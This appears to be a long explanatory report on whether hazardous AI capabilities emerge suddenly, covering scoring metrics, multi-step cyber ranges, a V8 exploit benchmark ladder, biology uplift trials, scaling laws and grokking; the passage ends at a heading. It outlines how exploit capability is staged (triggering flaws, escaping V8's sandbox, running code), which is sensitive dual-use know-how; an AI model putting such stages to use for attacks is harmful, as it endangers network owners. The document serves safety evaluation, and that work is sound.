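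Useful success can also rise quickly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Berti and colleagues report accuracies in three-digit addition of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, while accuracy on individual digits, as noted earlier, improved smoothly. The second model used slightly less than twice the compute of the first, which gives an s of about 7.6. At that rate, a skill would go from 5% to about 83% in a single fourfold interval. Over the much wider gap between the second model and the largest, s averaged about 3.4, which would take the same skill only to 29%. Three models are too few to show how long the steep stretch lasted, which a developer would need to know to choose an interval.

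Continuous scores are still worth collecting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming emergence, researchers replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, separate easy questions from hard ones and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. An improving continuous score can show a safety team that a model is getting closer to a skill on which its accuracy is still zero, provided the team compares the score with what guessing would achieve.

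### Where the dispute stands

Later research has moved away from both of the original positions. Berti and colleagues accept that metrics exaggerate some jumps but reject the claim that emergence disappears under better ones. Their evidence includes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, memorisation rose sharply, and the transition was visible in the loss. A developer could cross such a point by changing the mix of training data, without using more compute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training that appear in several continuous measures at once.

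Evidence from large collections of models seems to count against sudden emergence. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But their curves average over many models, and an average can rise smoothly even if each model either has a skill or lacks it.

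In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the results split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but training only one model at each size could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The split persisted when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

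They found a similar split in a real language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer in 80 random ways. They then trained each copy further on news text with some multiple-choice questions from MMLU mixed in. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still failed while others scored at or above the level of guessing, and above 20% every copy reached at least that level. A version three times larger succeeded consistently on the 10% mix. Nobody has repeated this with hundreds of full training runs of frontier models, which would be prohibitively expensive, so it isn't known how often dangerous skills split this way. Where they do, one model's failure at an assessment is weak evidence about the next model, because a second run of the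 same size on the same data could succeed.

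## Do hazardous tasks look sudden because of how they are scored?

Many dangerous-capability tests are scored much like exact match, with a model getting credit only if it finishes an attack. Small gains at each step can then produce a large gain in finished attacks, just as small gains per token can produce a large gain in fully correct long answers. Some testers also record partial progress, so researchers can check how much less sudden the gains look under a finer score.

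### How long attacks magnify small gains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

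Suppose a model has the same chance p of completing each of the 32 steps in an attack, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole attack is then p³², and the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³².

| Chance of success at each step | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 15.3 |
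| 98% | 52.4% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27.2 |

Moving from 90% to 95% halves the failures at each step and makes a complete attack more than five times as likely.

A complete attack can go from the alert level to the threshold within Google DeepMind's old testing interval, a sixfold rise in effective compute, even though no single step improves steeply. If the earlier alert level of 5% and threshold of 50% are applied to complete attacks, they correspond to success rates of about 91% and 98% at each step. If skill at each step follows the flatter of the two curves from the interval calculations (s = 2), a fourfold rise in effective compute takes complete attacks from 5% to about 40%, and a sixfold rise takes them to about 52%. A single-step task that also started at 5% would reach only 15% and 20%.

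Real attacks differ from this calculation because agents can often try again. If a model may retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, a 90% chance of success per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4% to 72.5%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the benefit of retrying depends heavily on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose a task has k steps, and an agent can make B attempts at individual steps in total, each with probability p of success. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps its progress. With four steps, a 1% chance at each and 20 attempts, keeping progress makes completion about 250 times as likely.

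Successes at different steps can also be correlated. A model that has understood the network may do well at many steps in a row, and multiplying the chances of success at each step would then underestimate the chance of a complete attack.

Bottlenecks have the opposite effect, and partial scores can then hide a real jump. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first 31 steps of a 32-step attack but only 10% of the time at the last, so it completes about 7% of attacks. If the next model matches it on the first 31 steps and reaches 99% on the last, it completes 72.5% of attacks, but the partial score, the average number of steps completed, rises only from 26.6 to 27.2.

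### Partial and full credit on AISI's ranges

AISI counts both the steps a model completes and the attacks it finishes. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and with the leading American models. The table adds two Anthropic models from AISI's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI received. The last column gives the completion rate that the p³² formula predicts from the average number of steps completed.

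| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Prediction if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 22 | 3 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best | 80% |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 look equally harmless if only complete attacks count, because neither completed one, but Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the steps. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview also looks more gradual in steps, from 16 to 22, than in complete attacks, from none to the first recorded on this range.

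Every row has fewer completions than the formula predicts. Ten attempts are too few to prove a shortfall for any one model, but the pattern is what one would expect if some of the later steps are harder than the rest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such a case, in which GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that the step counts alone don't explain a stall. The model may lack the cyber skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

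The second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six out of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three out of ten.

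Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives every other model a zero on Cooling Tower. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, could not include the later version's Cooling Tower result in its cyber index because AISI had published no average number of steps for it. Nobody can tell from the completion counts alone how close the first version had come to finishing.

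### Sixteen rungs instead of one

A finer scale exists for a narrower skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, give a model one of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixed it. They then score the model on 16 separate achievements in five tiers:

- Reaching the faulty code (two achievements).
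- Triggering the flaw, for instance by causing a crash (three).
- Controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks (four).
- Reading or writing memory outside the sandbox, or learning where the program keeps its data (five).
- Redirecting the program, and finally running code of the attacker's choice (two).

The grader checks each achievement automatically. For example, it tests whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox by hiding a random number there and checking whether the model's code returns it. It repeats the check with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass by memorising an address. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached a tier in at least one of three attempts.

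| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

A test that gave credit only for running code would have scored the first four models at zero. The ladder separates Haiku 4.5, which could seldom trigger a flaw, from models that reached the sandbox. It also shows partial progress by Kimi K3, which scored 32% in the test by UK AISI and CAISI without running its own code on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models ran their own code on 20 flaws on average.

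But the gap between Mythos Preview and the other models remains even with the finer score. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the escape from the sandbox a "capability cliff". Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled memory inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and escaped on none. Mythos Preview escaped on 21, and on 18 of those it went on to run its own code. A model that can escape has little further to go to a complete exploit, so a tester who sees a model stuck at the sandbox can't assume that it is still several rounds of progress away from one.

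The ladder was also too late to help anyone anticipate Mythos Preview, because Lee and Brumley published it in May 2026 and Anthropic had announced the model in April. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model when it was announced.

A benchmark can produce a graded score without giving partial credit. ExploitGym, a second benchmark that Cheng and colleagues discuss, is strictly pass or fail, but it covers 898 flaws of varying difficulty. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. The rise was tenfold, but it started above zero, and a developer with earlier results on the same set could have plotted a trend.

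### Limits at the bottom and the top

Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a tester can rule out only rates above 26% at 95% confidence. For larger samples, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) approximates the 95% upper limit on the success rate as 3/K after K failures and no successes.

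To rule out a success rate above 5%, a tester needs to see 59 failures in a row. AISI estimates that one full-length range attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 59 would cost about $5,000. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost roughly seven times as much per attempt as Opus 4.7. Even if range attempts cost seven times as much, the total would be about $35,000, which a large developer could afford for its most important tests.

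Testers can learn more from each failure by testing the steps of a task separately. Suppose a task has four steps, the tester starts the model from a prepared position at each one, and the model fails all ten attempts at every step. From these 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate with 97.5% confidence that if every failure in a real attack sends the model back to the start, its chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the model keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten attempts. By comparison, after 40 failures at the whole task, its success rate could still be as high as about 9% per attempt. The calculation assumes that the model does no better in a real attack than from the prepared positions, which the test can't confirm.

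A model that already passes every task in a test can't show further improvement on it. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the stronger version of Mythos Preview looked similar on saturated benchmarks, but harder tests such as ExploitBench revealed a large gap. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. Replacing saturated tests doesn't guarantee that scores will rise gradually. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

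A test can also stop a model too early. No model in AISI's tests finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded zero completions even for Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that later generations of models generally gain more from large budgets, because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. On The Last Ones, three of the five models in the study were still improving at 100 million tokens.

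AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. That is nearly three doublings, more than the buffer in the earlier example with the 16-hour threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. A developer who keeps a small budget will underestimate recent models, and one who raises it between assessments will see a jump that comes partly from the larger budget. The effect varies by field, and McFadyen and colleagues saw almost no benefit from larger budgets on a set of medical questions.

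### Does harm need the whole chain?

Still, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that tracks harm. An attacker who has completed 31 of the 32 steps hasn't taken over the network, and Lee and Brumley stress that crashing a program is fundamentally different from running code on it. If the damage comes only with the last step, the steep rise in complete attacks is a steep rise in danger, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

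Repeated attempts make the rise in danger even steeper. If the model completes each step 90% of the time, an attacker with ten independent attempts has about a 29% chance of completing at least one attack. At 95% per step, the chance is 88%. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that some exploits may allow only one attempt, which makes reliability valuable.

In other cases, harm doesn't depend on the model finishing the task alone. In the example with the difficult last step, the model completes 7% of attacks by itself, but a human expert who did that step could complete about 73% with the model's help. A score for unaided completion would badly understate the danger of the two working together. Intruders may also steal data or do other damage before they control the whole network.

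Even where only complete attacks matter, testers need advance warning of them. On The Last Ones, the step count gave some warning. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview produced the first complete attacks in April. Opus 4.6 would have triggered an alert set at half the chain about two months before those attacks, when the completion score was still zero. But testers could not have told from the 16 steps how soon the first complete attack would follow, and two months is not long to build safeguards.

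The ExploitBench results are less encouraging, because a model's progress inside the sandbox does little to predict when it will escape. Partial scores are therefore more useful for raising an alert than for predicting when a model will complete an attack. A developer could base the capability threshold on complete attacks and the alert level on partial progress. It could also record where each model gets stuck and test that step separately. A model that can do every step but one should count as close to the threshold, even if it has never finished an attack.

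### Graded scores in biology

Biology has a comparable measure of partial progress, though it takes far longer to produce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the laboratory trial with 153 participants. The novices in the trial attempted a series of tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial found no significant effect of AI on completion. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with just the internet. That result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

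The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, where models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. As on the cyber ranges, counting steps revealed both progress that was not visible in the completion rate and a likely bottleneck.

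The trial tested one generation of models, so it can't show whether novices get further with each new one. A developer would have to repeat it with later models to find out, and the trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Computer-based tests avoid the laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On questions with several correct options, the researchers also gave partial credit, based on how many options a participant would have to add or remove to correct their answer. But an answer with one wrong reagent can be nearly correct on the test and still be useless in the laboratory. These scores also don't measure the manual skill that Hong and colleagues' participants needed.

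## Why can overall progress be predictable and a particular skill surprising?

Step counts and partial credit show how far a model has got today. To choose a buffer, a developer also has to estimate how far the next model will get. Researchers can forecast very accurately how well a future model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it can do a particular task.

### From compute to loss

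As developers add compute, a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) writes the law as

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is training compute, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If b were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above c, and the fourth increase would remove the same share as the first.

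A developer can therefore fit the curve to small models and extend it to a large one. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. The forecast was highly accurate, though it was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That gap is far larger than the widest of the developers' old testing intervals, which was a sixfold rise in compute.

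Low loss is not dangerous in itself, so a safety forecast must also predict task performance from loss. This second prediction is much less reliable. Lower loss usually comes with better scores across a broad range of tasks, but scores on any one task can depart from that pattern.

### How an average hides a jump

The central thesis of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, is that overall progress can be predictable while a particular skill is surprising. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. One task draws on a tiny part of what a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss over all text falls smoothly.

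A small example shows how little one task counts. Take an index that averages 100 tasks, one of them hazardous.

| | 99 ordinary tasks | Hazardous task | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Next model, without a jump | 52% | 0% | 51.5% |
| Next model, with a jump | 52% | 100% | 52.5% |

If a model's score on the hazardous task jumps from 0% to 100%, an index that averages 100 tasks ends up only one point higher than it would otherwise have been. Anyone looking only at the index would probably mistake that point for noise. Even if all 100 tasks jumped from 0% to 100%, the average could rise in a nearly straight line, as long as the jumps were evenly spaced in time.

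A model can gain a skill with almost no change in its overall loss, because that loss is an average over all tokens. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to zero, that lowers its overall loss by only 0.00003.

Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition as one example of an abrupt improvement. They also cited DeepMind's Gopher, whose versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A third example was Google's program-writing models, which went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. As the dispute over metrics showed, strict scoring and wide gaps between models may explain some of this abruptness. Even so, a forecaster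 could not have told from the overall loss which skill would improve next.

Some skills are not included in any average score. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any input, so its developer may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

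### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill before GPT-4 had finished training. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

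This is the longest successful forecast of a skill discussed here, but OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The method therefore cannot forecast a skill that all the small models lack, which is the case that worries safety testers most.

The forecast was also for an average across problems, the mean logarithm of their pass rates. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 100% have the same mean logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 10% each, so someone could forecast that mean perfectly and still not know whether the model can solve either problem reliably. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

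Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been in the wrong direction. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first gives worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The prompt then describes a bet where the odds and the outcome disagree, such as one with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10, which the bettor lost. The right answer is that the bet was worth taking, but a model may have learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes.

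### Where the link from loss to tasks breaks

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation of each score to find the step at which predictability disappears. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2023 "mirage" paper.

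The calculation starts with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The tester then compares this probability with those of the other options on the question, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. At each stage, the team measured how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. After the comparison with the other options, only 40% did, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

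Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, so that each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A larger model can therefore give the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still miss a question that the smaller one got right, because the probability it gives one wrong option has grown faster.

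These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on whether a wrong option was close to overtaking the right one. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper used to smooth out jumps, did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. To forecast accuracy, a researcher would have to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, so such forecasts might be possible. But when models gave the right option the same probability on different questions, the probability they gave wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

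Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or climbed suddenly.

A task's trend could also change with the details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. For one reading-comprehension task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

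The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and fairly small models, so it is not an estimate for hazardous skills in frontier models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make scaling more regular. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite result, that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law when researchers fit it directly to compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to extend a model's past scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. That average could still include a 66-point error on one task if the other 65 were off by one point each.

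Part of the conflict may come from what researchers hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. That relationship may not hold if a developer changes the data between models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can also shift task performance substantially with no change in pre-training compute.

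### Three attempts to forecast particular skills

#### Using other benchmarks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 existing open models from 21 families, rather than training new ones, and looked at which scores rose together. A single measure, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three measures together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the measures rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more ability from the same compute.

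The team then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task rise in a straight line with these measures. This gives the same S-shaped curve as in the interval calculations, with general ability in place of compute. They tested the assumption by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting how stronger ones would do on four tasks from the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, they accurately forecast the rise in success from models that mostly did poorly. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still accurate. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models.

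These results are the best evidence that some apparently sudden skills are predictable. But the method estimates how performance on a task relates to general ability, so it works only if some models have begun to succeed at the task and that relation continues to hold. The 97% describes variation on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and a hazardous skill could depend on something these benchmarks don't measure.

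#### Fine-tuning today's models

For a skill that every existing model lacks, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a different method. They found that training a model briefly on a task makes the ability appear at a weaker stage than it would from prompting alone. The more examples the model trains on, the earlier the ability appears. The team therefore fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, recorded the loss at which performance began to rise, and fitted

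E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where E is that loss, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how far ahead they could predict, alongside the developers' old testing intervals.

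| Benchmark | Warning, as a multiple of training compute | Longest old interval covered |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 | Fourfold (Anthropic) |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 | Twofold (OpenAI) |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 | Twofold (OpenAI) |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 | None |

No forecast reached as far as Google DeepMind's sixfold interval. All the models in the test had similar designs, so the comparison also assumes that only the amount of compute changes. This kind of forecast predicts where improvement begins but not how quickly performance will then rise, so it could more easily support an alert than a prediction of when a model will cross a threshold.

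Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of its problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger Llama 2 model to test the forecast on. A safety team that used the method on a hazardous skill would have to teach its models that skill and guard the results.

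#### Extending a trend in time

Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a frontier model, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast from release dates instead. They extended the trend in Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert a future rating into a benchmark score. On past data for six general benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates.

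The forecasts for January 2026 were published in February 2025. The lower forecast assumes the model has a simple set of tools, and the higher one assumes it has the best publicly known set-up.

| Benchmark | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | None |

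The higher forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below that forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that new reasoning methods might make their forecasts too low, but this one was not too low.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on this benchmark with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, so a forecast for a hazardous skill has to account for improvements in tools as well as in models.

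Forecasts of when models would reach a given score were much less precise. The central estimate for matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range spans more than fifteen six-month testing intervals. Such forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that public records seldom give both compute and capability for the same system, and that benchmark revisions sometimes changed the scale of the scores.

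### Forecasting one hazardous skill

A typical error of 9.5 points would be acceptable for many purposes, but it matters when a forecast is close to a danger threshold. Suppose a tester forecasts that the next model will succeed at a hazardous task 40% of the time, and the threshold is 50%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the model has about a one-in-seven chance of crossing the threshold. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the tester would have to raise the alert whenever the forecast exceeded about 34%.

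Now suppose the tester makes the same 40% forecast for 20 hazardous skills, with independent errors. The typical error in the average of all 20 is only about two points, but the chance that at least one skill crosses its threshold is about 96%. Real errors are partly shared between skills, which would lower that probability, while sudden jumps would make large misses more common than under a bell curve. A good record of forecasting the average therefore does little to rule out a surprise in one skill.

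The tester therefore needs a separate forecast for each skill, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most methods require either a family of models at several sizes or scores already higher than a model without the skill would get. A developer can train such a family, but outside testers usually can't.

Particular capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), traced part of the disagreement to differing definitions of emergence.

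The rest of the disagreement is about evidence, and developers could supply more of it. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to record forecasts for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. If developers did this for hazardous skills and published how far off their forecasts were, testers could use the measured error to set a buffer.

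## Do neural networks learn some skills abruptly?

Forecasting any one hazardous skill depends on how neural networks acquire skills. Strict metrics and wide gaps between models explain some reported jumps, but several theories predict that learning itself can be abrupt, whatever metric testers use.

A network may learn a skill abruptly during training, going from lacking it to having it within a few steps. This is different from a skill appearing abruptly with scale, which means that a finished model lacks the skill and a somewhat larger one has it. If every model learns a skill suddenly after the same amount of text, and all are trained past that point, a developer who tests only the finished models sees no jump because they all have the skill. The developer sees a jump between models when the smaller model's training ends just before the sudden change and the larger model's ends just after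 it.

### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then quickly start to get those right too. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens during the delay in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly, but it came close to 100% on the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

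The team then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. To score a candidate answer c to the sum a + b, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where the frequency w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. The result is largest when c is correct. At any one frequency some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the cosines at five frequencies, which reinforce one another only at the correct answer. The network got much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies, and it improved when they removed everything except those five.

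Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on both old and new pairs barely changed, but its answers increasingly relied on the five frequencies. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, in the last stage of this gradual change, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking a network's internal weights, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar three-stage process in two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the solution doesn't need.

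Nobody could have used these measurements as a warning the first time, because the researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network. They also wrote that they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come. Grokking also depends on a shortage of data. With enough training pairs, the gap between the losses on training pairs and new pairs disappeared, although both losses still fell sharply partway through training. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations based on perfect memorisation are unlikely to help when a model seldom sees the same example twice during training.

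### Long plateaus without memorisation

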